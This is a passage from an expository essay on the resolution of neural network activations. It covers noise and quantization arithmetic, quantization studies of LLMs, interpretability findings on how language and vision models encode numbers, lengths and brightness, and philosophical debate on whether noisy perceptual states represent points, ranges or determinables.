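and d′ equals Δs multiplied by the square root of I(s). The Cramér–Rao bound turns this into a limit on estimation. Any unbiased estimate of s, meaning one that is right on average, has a variance of at least 1/I(s), so its standard deviation is at least σ/|f′(s)|. A biased estimate can vary less. For example, memories of colours could vary less if they shifted towards the best example of a category, but most of them would then be wrong in a consistent direction. If σ changes with s, the size of the noise is itself a clue to the magnitude, and the formula needs another term.

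Rounding adds an error of its own. If the stored values are a distance Δ apart, the error lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. When it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval, its average square is

Δ² / 12

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.29Δ. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, use this approximation, which they credit to a 1948 paper by W. R. Bennett. It works well when the steps are small compared with the spread of the values. One extra bit roughly halves the step and so cuts the variance to a quarter. Wasted range is expensive for the same reason. In an example from Helcig and colleagues, a network's weights lie between −0.8 and 1.2, but the stored values are centred on zero and run from −1.2 to 1.2. The steps are 20% larger than they need to be, and the error variance is 44% larger.

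The last formula gives the capacity of an activation, the greatest average amount of information that one reading of it can carry:

C = ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. The formula again assumes Gaussian noise. A reading that carries C bits provides as much information as identifying one of 2ᶜ equally likely levels without error.

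### An example with brightness

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and one activation equals the brightness plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two patches that differ in brightness by 0.02 then have a d′ of 1. The Fisher information is 1/0.02², or 2,500, so no unbiased estimate of brightness from one reading can have a standard deviation below 0.02.

One way to count the brightnesses such an activation can separate is to give each level a band that extends two standard deviations to either side. Each band is then 0.08 wide, and about 12 fit between 0 and 1. A brightness at the centre of its band produces an activation inside that band about 95% of the time. The activation itself contains no boundaries, and the count depends on how many mistakes we accept. Bands that extend one standard deviation to either side give 25 levels with 68% reliability, and bands that extend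 three give 8 levels with 99.7%.

The capacity formula doesn't require this choice. If all brightnesses are equally common, the signal's variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. The noise variance is 0.0004, so the SNR is about 208 and the capacity is about 3.9 bits. Only a signal with a bell-shaped distribution reaches this upper limit. Evenly spread brightnesses convey about 3.6 bits, equivalent to 12 perfectly separated levels.

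Suppose the hardware divides the range into equal steps and stores the midpoint of whichever step the activation falls in. With 8 bits there are 256 steps, each about 0.004 wide, and the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.001. Independent errors combine by adding their variances, so the total standard deviation is still 0.02 to two decimal places. With 4 bits there are 16 steps, each 0.0625 wide, and the rounding error is about 0.018, almost as large as the noise. The total is then about 0.027, a third more than the noise alone. So 8-bit rounding removes almost no usable information from this activation, because the noise has already made the last digits unreliable, but 4-bit rounding removes some.

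A network can represent brightness much more precisely by combining units. If 100 units each carry the same brightness with independent noise, their average has a standard deviation of 0.02 divided by √100, or 0.002. The same two-standard-deviation bands now give about 125 levels instead of 12. But the network has to store the average in a fine enough format. If it rounds the average to 16 steps, the error goes back up to 0.018.

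The noise also has to be independent from unit to unit. If a tenth of each unit's noise variance is shared by all the units, the average of 100 units has a standard deviation of 0.0066, and adding more units cannot bring it below 0.0063. Units that all take input from the same few pixels share the camera's noise in those pixels, and averaging cannot remove it. They share much less noise if their inputs come from different parts of a large, uniform patch.

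### Recovering values between the steps

The average of rounded units is as coarse as the units themselves if there is no noise and they all round in the same places. With 16 steps, one step runs from 0.375 to 0.4375, and its midpoint is about 0.406. Brightnesses of 0.41 and 0.43 both fall within it. Without noise, all 100 units store 0.406 for either brightness, so the average is also 0.406 for both.

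If noise enters before the rounding, a group of units can distinguish brightnesses that would otherwise round to the same value. At a brightness of 0.43, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 pushes about 35% of the units over the upper edge of the step, and these store the next value, 0.469. Hardly any fall below the lower edge, so the stored values average about 0.428. At a brightness of 0.41, only about 8% of the units cross the upper edge and 4% the lower one, and the average is about 0.409. With 100 units, each average typically varies by about 0.003 or less, so the network can easily distinguish the two brightnesses.

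Engineers sometimes add noise for this purpose and call it dither. In the example, the noise leaves a systematic error of up to 0.003, because noise of 0.02 is small compared with steps of 0.0625. Larger noise would reduce that error but make each unit less reliable. A network can get a similar benefit without noise if its units round at different points, because their errors then differ and partly cancel.

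The coarseness of single activations therefore puts no fixed limit on how finely a whole layer can carry a magnitude. A layer of 100 units, each with only sixteen possible values, can separate more than a hundred brightnesses. A fine number format also doesn't guarantee fine discrimination. An FP32 activation has millions of possible values between 0 and 1, but with noise of 0.02 it separates only about 12 brightnesses.

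### How many digits networks use

Engineers round weights and activations to make large networks cheaper to run. They usually measure the effect on performance as recovery, the rounded network's test score as a percentage of the original 16-bit network's score. Rounding a weight changes the calculation in the same way for every input, while rounding activations limits the values that carry information about each input, as in the brightness example.

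| Experiment | Models | Weights | Activations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtić and colleagues | Llama 3.1, three sizes | 8-bit | 8-bit | 99.75% on average |
| Kurtić and colleagues | Llama 3.1, three sizes | 4-bit | 16-bit | 99.36% on average |
| Helcig and colleagues | Four Qwen and Llama models | about 4-bit | 16-bit | 97.6% to 99.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, smallest size | 8-bit | 8-bit | 98.9% to 100.7% |
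| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, smallest size | 4-bit | 8-bit | 95.1% to 99.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, smallest size | 4-bit | 4-bit | 87.3% to 96.8% |

These language models lose almost no performance with 8-bit weights and activations. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits is also fairly safe. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well causes the clearest losses. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports a similar drop for the smallest Llama 3.1 model, whose recovery fell from more than 99% with 8 bits to between 93.8% and 95.8% with a 4-bit format for both weights and activations. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) points out that rounding activations adds an error that better rounding of the weights cannot remove.

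Recovery depends on the rounding method as well as the number of stored values. Zhang and colleagues got recoveries from 87.3% to 96.8% with the same 4-bit format, depending on how they transformed the numbers before rounding and how they corrected for the errors. *DualQuant* (2026) reports that one existing method failed completely on three Qwen models when both weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits. A smaller rounding error doesn't always improve recovery. *Replay the Curvature* reports that when only the weights of a very large Qwen model were rounded to 4 bits, one change of method reduced the error in the weights but lowered recovery from 98.8% to 96.3%.

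Some losses from rounding show up only on difficult tasks. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends 8-bit weights and activations, or 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, as lossless settings for models that reason at length, but finds larger losses on harder problems. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that rounding only the weights to 4 bits significantly lowered one model's scores on law-school admission, mathematics and science tests.

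Test scores can also stay the same when rounding changes a network's outputs, so Helcig and colleagues compared the probabilities that the original and rounded models gave to each possible next token. They measured the overlap by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token. If the original gives "red" 60% and "crimson" 40%, and the rounded model gives them 55% and 45%, the overlap is 55% + 40% = 95%. One 4-bit version of a Llama model kept 99.9% of its test score, but its average overlap with the original was only about 95%. Reaching 99% overlap required between 5 and 6.6 bits per weight on average, whereas as few as 3.3 bits were enough to keep 99% of the test scores. These experiments rounded only the weights, not the activations.

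The results for 8-bit activations suggest that language models rarely need the last digits of a 16-bit activation to do well on these tests. One possible reason is that the last digits carry only noise and irrelevant detail, as in the example with 256 steps. Another is that they carry useful information that the network can also get by combining other units. The losses at 4 bits suggest that 16 values per activation are often too few, but very large activations may cause some of those losses, because they widen the steps for all the numbers that share their scale.

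None of these tests involves comparing two nearly equal brightnesses, so a network could get worse at telling them apart without its score dropping. The closest evidence comes from models that take images as well as text. Zhang and colleagues tested a Qwen model of this kind with 4-bit weights and activations, and it kept between 92.7% and 97.4% of its score. They also found that the part that processes images was less sensitive to rounding than the part that processes language. But their tests involved tasks such as reading text in pictures and interpreting charts, which usually don't depend on exact shades.

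An experimenter could test directly whether noise sets the limit on discrimination by showing a network pairs of patches that differ slightly in brightness, training a simple classifier to pick the brighter one from a single layer's activations, and repeating this with fewer and fewer bits per activation. If it does, the smallest detectable difference should stay the same at first and increase only when the rounding error approaches the size of the noise. In the brightness example, that happens at around 16 steps for a single unit. For a whole layer, it could happen with fewer steps, because averaging across units can recover values between the steps.

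## How trained networks encode magnitudes

In the brightness example, each activation was the brightness plus some noise, but real networks don't have to work this way. A network learns its own code for a magnitude during training, and researchers then have to work out what the code is. Much of the detailed work is on numbers, dates and lengths of text in language models, where researchers can vary the magnitude exactly and check the model's answers.

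### Reading a value and changing it

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a magnitude from a network's activations. To make a linear probe, they run the network on many inputs of known magnitude, record one layer's activations, and find the direction in those activations that best predicts the magnitude. The probe's typical error on new inputs shows how finely that layer distinguishes values, though a more complex probe might detect finer differences.

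A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about the magnitude, but the network may not use this information. Similarly, a passenger can tell roughly how fast a car's engine is turning from its sound, but the sound doesn't help move the car. A probe can also succeed just because it has far more weights than numbers to fit. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, trained probes on layers with 4,096 activations, using only 26 different numbers. The probes fitted the numbers perfectly at every layer, but they could have fitted almost any other 26 values just as well.

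Williams and colleagues count a network as representing a magnitude only if the encoding plays a role in driving behaviour. A probe alone can't establish this, so researchers have to intervene on the activations. In ablation, they remove part of the activations and see what the network can no longer do. In patching, they replace some activations with those from another input. For example, if a network is given the number 20 and researchers patch in activations it produces for 30, it should answer as though it had been given 30, provided it uses those activations to encode the number. Researchers compare the result with the effect of equally large changes in random directions, because any large disturbance could affect the answer.

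A failed intervention is harder to interpret. If changing activations along one direction has no effect, the network may not use the magnitude, or it may use other directions that encode it.

### A compressed scale along one direction

The simplest code is a single direction along which the activation increases with the magnitude. If the activation increases by the same amount from 10 to 11 as from 100 to 101, and the noise is constant, the network can distinguish 10 from 11 as well as it can distinguish 100 from 101. If the steps get smaller as the numbers get larger, the scale is compressed and the network distinguishes small numbers better than large ones.

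Human perception often follows Weber's law, which says that the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the magnitude:

ΔS / S = k

The constant k is called the Weber fraction. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 12 from 10, or 120 from 100. A logarithmic scale with constant noise σ produces Weber's law. The slope of log s is 1/s, so two nearby magnitudes have a discriminability d′ of Δs/(sσ), which depends on their relative difference, Δs/s.

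AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for such a scale in six language models. They used groups of numbers close to successive powers of ten, and recorded each model's activations when it was about to repeat one of the numbers. They found the direction along which the activations varied most and measured the gaps between the average positions of successive groups. Each gap would be ten times as large as the one before on a linear scale, and the same size on a logarithmic scale. The fitted ratio of each gap to the one before was between 0.54 and 1.33, so the scales were close to logarithmic or even more compressed. The numbers were in nearly the right order along this direction in five of the models, but not in Llama 3.1-8B.

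The result depends on how researchers choose the direction. When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead looked for the direction that best predicted the numbers themselves, they found less compression, and the order for Llama 3.1-8B was nearly right. A layer can therefore contain several scales for the same magnitude, and a later layer could read any of them, depending on its weights.

Cacioli measured the distance between the activations for every pair of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, which avoided having to choose a direction. In the best layers of a Llama 3 model, the difference between the numbers' logarithms accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, whereas their ordinary difference accounted for 14% to 32%. A Mistral model and a Qwen model also had compressed scales. In Llama and Mistral, a linear scale was not the best fit for numbers, durations or lengths at any of the 16 layers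 in the main analysis. The activations were almost identical in the two 16-bit number formats, FP16 and bfloat16, so rounding does not explain the compression.

A likely cause is how often different numbers appear in text. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of a whole number n was roughly proportional to 1/n^0.77. A code with limited room makes fewer errors overall if it gives more room to common values. The evidence is only correlational, because Cacioli did not train models on text with different number frequencies.

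Compression can also favour the high end of a scale. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model released in 2019, encodes the years from 1900 to 1999. The years lie along a curve in almost perfect order, and distances along it closely match differences in log(2019 − year). By this formula, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. If noise were the same all along the curve, the model would therefore distinguish recent years most precisely, but the researchers did not test whether the model uses the curve.

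### Whether models use the compressed scale

Cacioli also asked the models which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger quantity. Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89.2% when one was three times the other. Corrected for the order of the options, its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 given for people, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's estimate was 0.18, with an even wider interval, and Mistral's was 0.53. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio.

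Noise on a logarithmic scale can't explain all of Llama's mistakes. If the noise produced a threshold of 20%, Llama should almost never be wrong about quantities that differ by a factor of three, yet it was wrong about one time in ten. Some of the mistakes probably occurred when Llama converted words into quantities, since it was right 99.9% of the time with ordinary numerals.

The interventions give only weak evidence that the models use the scale. At an early layer of Llama, moving the activations along the magnitude direction changed the probability of its answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as moving them in random directions. At a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times as large as for random directions. Llama may use the magnitude at the early layer and use the later pattern for something else, such as predicting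 which words will follow. Alternatively, it may read the later pattern from directions other than the one tested, which came from one of the probes that fitted too easily.

### A curved line covered by overlapping bands

The strongest evidence that a network uses a finely graded code comes from a model that counts characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to work out how many characters the current line already contains. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines and decide whether the next word will fit.

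The researchers found ten directions, which they call features, that are each most active for a certain range of character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At 50 characters both would be about equally active, and at 47 the first would be more active. Because the ranges overlap, the relative activations of two or three features can indicate a count much more exactly than any one feature could alone. Together, the ten features closely reproduce the average activations for 150 counts.

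The bands get wider as the count increases, so the features distinguish short lengths more finely than long ones. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular location, and note that similar widening is common in animals' perception of number. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, an informal follow-up on other language models, also reports features whose activity rises and then falls as the position in the line increases.

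The average activations for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. Fitting all the counts along a straight line would be difficult. Neighbouring counts must be some minimum distance apart for the network to distinguish them despite the noise, so the line would have to be 149 times that long. The activations for high counts would then be very large, which causes problems because the network repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard size. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without such large activations. But the curve bends back on itself, so the activations for certain distant counts are partly alike and interfere somewhat with each other.

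A linear probe can make such a code look like a single, almost exact scale when it isn't. A linear probe on an early layer accounted for 98.5% of the variation in character count, but if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, its typical error would still be about 5 characters. When the researchers trained a more flexible set of probes, with one for each count, the typical error was also 5.

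To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token should have been a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. They also directly changed the model's representation of the character count. In one sentence, the current line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters including its space and full stop. The model normally predicted a line break. When the researchers replaced the average activations for 42 with those for other counts, the probability of a line break changed accordingly. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to produce this effect.

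The model compares the count with the line width using several attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Each head is sensitive to a different range of remaining space. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it cannot distinguish them. The outputs of other heads change most between 5 and 15 or between 10 and 20 characters, and the heads' combined output separates all these values about equally well. A single component can therefore have very uneven resolution even when the whole system does not.

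Some of the attention heads that measure the distance from the last line break also respond to the characters "@@", which mark a starting point in records of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary text, it drew these heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the model's prediction, so a representation with good resolution can still give the wrong value.

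### Codes that repeat

A third kind of code resembles the hands of a clock. The minute hand shows small differences in time but returns to the same position every hour, and the hour hand shows which hour it is. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar arrangement in three language models that were adding whole numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated the activations for a number a by a combination of these terms:

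a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term increases steadily, like the single direction above. Each cosine and sine pair gives the number a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. Together, the terms form what the researchers call a generalised helix. From one number to the next, the position moves 36 degrees around the circle of period 10 but only 3.6 degrees around the circle of period 100, so 42 and 43 are much easier to distinguish on the period-10 circle. However, 42 and 52 have the same position on that circle, and can be distinguished using the period-100 circle and the first term.

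In this formula, neighbouring numbers are as far apart near 90 as near 10, so the resolution is even along the scale. But in GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, the main direction of variation breaks sharply at 100, which suggests a separate code for three-digit numbers. Noise would also have an unusual effect on a repeating code. If it disturbed the slowly repeating parts more than the quickly repeating ones, the decoded number could have the right last digit but be off by ten.

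Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with those for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the model's score for the right answer by 8.34 on average. When they patched in only the part that the helix describes, the score still rose by 7.21. A smooth curve with the same number of terms, but no periodic ones, raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix damaged addition about as much as removing all of the number's activations. For multiplication, whole-number division and a simple equation, other combinations of directions worked better than the helix, so the models' representations of numbers must have structure beyond the helix.

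A repeating code is compatible with the evidence for compressed scales. All of Cacioli's test numbers above 15 were multiples of ten, which occupy the same position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so the distances between them would reveal little about a code that repeats every ten numbers. Cacioli planned to search for repeating patterns only if the logarithmic and similar models fitted badly, and they never did. The same activations may therefore contain both a compressed scale for rough size and circles for exact digits, which would also help explain why Llama can compare numerals almost perfectly.

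### Colour, contrast and length in vision models

A language model receives a numeral as an exact symbol, whereas a vision model has to infer brightness or length from pixels. Comparisons with human perception are less conclusive for vision models, partly because some of these comparisons measure something other than resolution.

In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) tested 50 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of activations. They chose 18 reference colours of equal luminance and, for each, an elliptical region of colours that people can't easily tell from it. They then took 250 colours from inside the region and 250 from outside, and selected the 250 whose activations were most similar to those for the reference colour. If an encoder grouped colours as people do, the selected colours would be the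 250 from inside the region. To measure the overlap between the selected set and the inside set, they divided the number of colours in both sets by the number in at least one. The best encoder averaged only about 0.22.

This score is hard to interpret because it is apparently worse than chance, which is surprising for networks whose activations vary systematically with colour. Choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 in both sets and 375 in at least one, for a score of about 0.33. Either the encoders group colours in a way that conflicts with human vision, or the calculation differed from the published description. Because both sets always contain 250 colours, the test compares only the shapes of the regions and can't show whether an encoder distinguishes colours more or less finely than people.

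In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) instead measured thresholds from behaviour. They tested eight models that accept images and text, showing them noise patterns from coarse to fine and asking whether each pattern was visible. The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered yes half the time. People are most sensitive to patterns of intermediate fineness. One small Qwen model had a sensitivity curve of similar shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but no model matched both the shape and the level of human sensitivity. Most were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones.

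The thresholds also changed with the wording of the question, even for the same images. Asking about a "texture" instead of a "pattern", for example, could change a model's answer. A yes-or-no threshold depends on how readily a model answers yes as well as on how well it distinguishes the images. Asking the model which of two images has higher contrast would reduce this problem. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for correlation in charts. It defines the just noticeable difference as the difference at which 75% of answers are correct, and calculates it the same way for a trained vision model and for people. The same method would work for brightness.

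Two other studies compare how models and people order or arrange stimuli. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), the correlation between models' contrast judgements and a human scale ranged from 0.14 to 0.86, but each correlation was based on only seven points. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) reports that models reproduced the human dimensions of lightness and grain size well, but reproduced the red-to-green dimension less well, with a correlation with people of 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for a large Qwen model. A model could put every image in the right order and still be unable to distinguish two very similar greys.

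There is some evidence of Weber's law in vision networks. *MindSet* (2024), which describes a set of psychological tests for such networks, reports an earlier finding that the image classifier VGG-16 showed a similar effect for the lengths of lines, but only in its late layers. The experiment did not test whether the just noticeable difference was a constant fraction of the length, and it found no reliable effect for image intensity (brightness).

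### Whether activations are finer than answers

All three codes are graded: neighbouring magnitudes produce similar activations, and the network does not need a separate unit for every value. If the noise in a code with many dimensions is equal in every direction, the slope in the formula for d′ becomes the distance the activations move for a small change in magnitude. This distance shrinks towards one end of a compressed scale and is constant along a regular helix. Overlapping bands can produce either pattern, depending on their widths and spacing.

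A network's activations must carry at least as much information about a magnitude as its answers do, because the answers are computed from them. If a model's answers are more exact than a probe's estimates, the probe has missed information in the activations, or the network has gathered more elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be an example. In the sentence about aluminum, the word was only two characters too long. If the early probes' errors were bell-shaped with a typical size of 5, the word would seem to fit about a third of the time. Yet the model predicts line breaks well for widths from 15 to 150 characters. Many of these cases are easy because the next word clearly fits or clearly does not, but Gurnee and colleagues also found that later components improve the count.

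A network's activations can also be much more informative than its answers. If the network has no noise between runs, even a one-step difference in a pixel's value will change the activations unless rounding removes it. But most of this detail may not affect what the network does. Cacioli found clear scales for durations and distances in Llama and Mistral, but both models answered at chance when asked to compare two durations or two distances. The comparisons mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed to convert the units even though they represented the magnitudes. In the contrast experiments, too, asking a different question about the same image could change the threshold.

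These results give two possible measures of a network's resolution. Probes estimate the smallest difference in a magnitude that the activations reliably register. Finely graded interventions, such as those on the character count, can estimate the smallest change in the activations' code for that magnitude that alters what the network does. The first measure can be much finer than the second, so a network's resolution depends on whether we count all the information in its activations or only the information it uses.

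## Whether an activation represents a value, a range or a determinable

Measuring how finely an activation varies with brightness does not tell us what the activation represents. In the earlier brightness example, one activation equals the brightness of a patch, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose this activation is 0.50. It might represent the patch's brightness as exactly 0.50, as between 0.46 and 0.54, or just as medium.

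These three contents would be accurate in different circumstances. Suppose "medium bright" covers brightnesses from 0.4 to 0.6. If the patch's brightness is 0.52, the point content is inaccurate and the other two are accurate. If it is 0.57, only "medium bright" is accurate. The contents also respond differently when the activation changes. If it rises to 0.51, the point moves to 0.51 and the range to 0.47–0.55, but "medium bright" stays the same.

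The number 0.50 alone does not determine whether the activation represents a value, a range or a determinable. If engineers doubled the activation to 1.00 and halved the weights that later layers apply to it, the network would behave the same. What the activation represents must therefore depend on how it relates to brightness, or on what the network does with it.

### An exact value that is almost always wrong

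We usually read a measuring instrument as giving a single value. A driver whose speedometer needle is at 50 takes the speed to be 50, even though the instrument is slightly inexact. If we read the activation the same way, its content is the best estimate of the brightness given that activation.

The best estimate depends on which brightnesses are common. If all are equally common, it is 0.50. If most patches are dark, with brightnesses normally distributed around a mean of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about 0.492. This is because an activation of 0.50 is then more likely to come from a slightly darker patch with upward noise than from a slightly brighter one with downward noise. The same activation could therefore have different point contents in different environments.

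Point content makes calculations easy to explain. If a later unit subtracts one patch's activation from another's, the result is a good estimate of the difference in brightness, which makes sense if each activation stands for one value. But almost every state is then slightly wrong. With continuous noise, the activation practically never equals the brightness. Even if brightness has only 256 levels, as in most image files, and the activation stands for the nearest level, that level is correct only about 8% of the time.

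Block argues that perception can't be mostly inaccurate, even by small amounts. He relies on the philosopher Tyler Burge, who holds that perceptual states have content only because of a history of accurate representation, in the perceiver's life and in the past of the species. Burge also argues that we can explain perceptual constancy, such as an object's apparent size staying stable as it moves away, only by assuming that the mechanisms behind it have the function of representing the environment accurately. For a network, the relevant history would presumably be its training.

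One reply is that small errors are harmless. An animal that sees a 51-centimetre gap as 50 centimetres wide can still get through it. Training also often penalises small errors less than large ones. If the penalty is the square of the error, an error of 0.02 receives a hundredth of the penalty for an error of 0.2. A network could therefore learn a very useful code for brightness without ever being exactly right.

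Prettyman argues in *Perceptual Precision* that inaccuracy can be useful. On this view, perceptual experience is designed to help people make fine distinctions among the properties that matter most for action, even if it misrepresents them. Prettyman acknowledges that the evidence for widespread inaccuracy is controversial, and proposes distinguishing perception from misperception by precision instead of accuracy.

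The reply shows that point content could survive Block's objection, but gives no reason to prefer it. Suppose a network has been shown a million patches, and its activation was within 0.04 of the true brightness about 95% of the time. If the activation represents a point, it was usually slightly wrong, whereas if it represents a range, it was right about 95% of the time. This history favours the range if content requires strict accuracy in the past, but fits both contents equally well if content requires only past success.

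### A range, and where it ends

If noisy states represent ranges, they can still be accurate. Block gives the example of someone who is represented as between 5 and 6 feet tall on one occasion and between 6 and 7 feet on another. Both representations are accurate if the person is exactly 6 feet tall. A patch with a brightness of 0.50 might produce activations of 0.48, 0.51 and 0.53 on three occasions. If each activation represents a range extending 0.04 on either side of its own value, the contents are 0.44–0.52, 0.47–0.55 and 0.49–0.57. All three are accurate because each range includes 0.50.

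*Representationalism, Phenomenal Variation, and the Prospects for Intervallic Content Proposals* reconstructs Block's reasoning about experience in a similar way. The same thing can look different on different occasions, and a representationalist has to explain this by a difference in content. The contents can differ and all be accurate only if they are ranges.

But it is hard to say where the range should end. If all brightnesses are equally common, a range of one standard deviation on either side (0.48–0.52) contains the true brightness 68% of the time, and a range of two (0.46–0.54) contains it 95% of the time. Nothing about the activation or its noise makes either range the one that the activation represents.

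Accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which range an activation represents, because widening a range never makes it right less often. If every activation represented the range from 0 to 1, the network could never misrepresent a brightness, but all its activations would represent the same thing. Choosing a rate of accuracy in advance isn't enough either, because different ranges can have the same rate. "Brighter than 0.467", for example, is also right 95% of the time. We could choose the shortest range that reaches 95%, but we would still need a reason to choose 95%.

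In *Phenomenal precision*, part of his commentary on Block, Fink suggests that a percept covers all the variation that the perceiver can't distinguish between two just noticeable differences. A percept of contrast that could be caused by anything within 1 percentage point of 20% would then be more precise than one that could be caused by anything within 3. Just noticeable differences could set the edges of the range in this way, but someone would still have to choose a rate, because a just noticeable difference is defined by a success rate that experimenters pick. An ideal observer who compares two patches using one activation from each will pick the brighter one 75% of the time if they differ by 0.019, and 95% of the time if they differ by 0.047.

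Another suggestion is that a content is as wide as the change in the stimulus that would leave it unaltered. Block rejects this as a definition of precision in *How not to clarify phenomenal precision*. In the dark or in a dust storm, the stimulus can change a lot without affecting what the person sees, so the definition would have to specify ideal conditions. Noise is also a problem, because even a tiny change in brightness alters the probability of every activation, but a much larger change might happen to leave the activation at 0.50 on a particular occasion.

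We could instead accept that the range has no sharp ends. Block's distinction between imprecision and vagueness allows a content to be both imprecise and vague, as in "about 0.50, give or take a few hundredths". An activation of 0.50 would then be clearly accurate for a brightness of 0.51 and clearly inaccurate for one of 0.70, but there might be no definite answer as to whether it is accurate for 0.545. That seems acceptable, because a history of mostly clearly accurate cases would still meet Burge's requirement. A probability distribution over brightnesses would also avoid sharp ends, though it would be a different kind of content.

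### Sets of possible scenes

Christopher Peacocke's theory of perceptual content generalises the idea of a range. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he describes the content of an experience as the set of ways of filling the space around the perceiver that fit the experience. Each way specifies where there are surfaces, which direction they face, and their colour and brightness. The experience is accurate if the actual scene is one of the ways in the set, and a sharper experience has a smaller set. The perceiver doesn't need concepts for any of these details, because the set is the theorist's tool for describing the content.

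A set can include one brightness, a narrow range or everything that counts as medium bright, so Peacocke's framework can describe all three candidate contents. It can also describe one patch as brighter than another when both have the same range, which separate ranges can't do. Suppose a network represents two patches as each having a brightness between 0.46 and 0.54, and also represents the left one as brighter. The set then includes a scene with 0.51 on the left and 0.49 on the right, but not the reverse. Papineau's difference detector, which registers that one surface is redder than its neighbour, could produce such contents.

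The framework does not determine where the set's edges lie. A scene with a brightness of 0.545 is either in the set or outside it, and we need another theory to decide which.

### Coarse content from coarse use

How a network uses an activation might determine how precise the activation's content is. For example, a network might control a camera's exposure by lengthening it when an activation is below 0.4, shortening it when the activation is above 0.6, and otherwise leaving it alone. If nothing else in the network uses the activation, 0.45 and 0.55 have the same effects. If a representation's function is to drive appropriate behaviour, as Williams and colleagues hold, there is little reason to give the activation a more exact content than dark, medium or bright, because the behaviour depends only on which of these the patch is.

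This sets boundaries for the content that don't depend on choosing 68% or 95%. Researchers could also find these boundaries with graded interventions like those on the character count.

Determinable content can be as narrow as range content. Stazicker's determinable lengths can span only a hundredth of a centimetre. If a range and a determinable cover the same values, they are accurate in the same circumstances. The camera example differs from the previous one mainly in that every activation from 0.4 to 0.6 has the same content, whereas the range in the previous example moved with the activation.

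Work on human perception gives some support to the idea that how a representation is used affects its content. Jung (2026) argues in *Beyond Veridicality* that two percepts can differ in content even when neither is an illusion, because content also depends on attention's role in guiding action. But this claim is about attention, and it does not imply that using a representation coarsely always makes its content coarse.

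The camera example is also unusually simple, because the network uses the activation for only one purpose. If another part of the network subtracted neighbouring activations to find the edges of objects, the difference between 0.45 and 0.55 would matter. We could then say that the activation has one content for each use, or that the finest use determines its content. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines several attention heads to estimate how much of a line is left. If we looked at only one head, we would give the character count a coarser content than the whole model's behaviour supports.

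Human perception of contrast raises the same problem. Block discusses an experiment by Mazviita Chirimuuta and David Tolhurst in which people studied patches with numbered levels of contrast, then tried to identify the level of a patch shown for half a second. They did well with up to four levels but much worse with more. Chirimuuta and Tolhurst also modelled the primary visual cortex, using data from monkeys. Their model carried 2.35 bits about contrast, equivalent to about five perfectly identified levels. Yet people can see much smaller differences between contrasts. A percept might therefore represent one of about five contrasts if its content depends on identification, but could be far more specific if it depends on comparison.

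Block doubts that the experiment reveals a limit on perception. One participant made 2 errors in 200 trials with four contrasts. With two easily distinguishable contrasts added, the same participant made 17 errors on the original four. Perception of those four presumably hadn't changed, so Block attributes the errors to working memory. If so, the errors show how precisely people can use a percept in one task, and the percept itself may be more precise.

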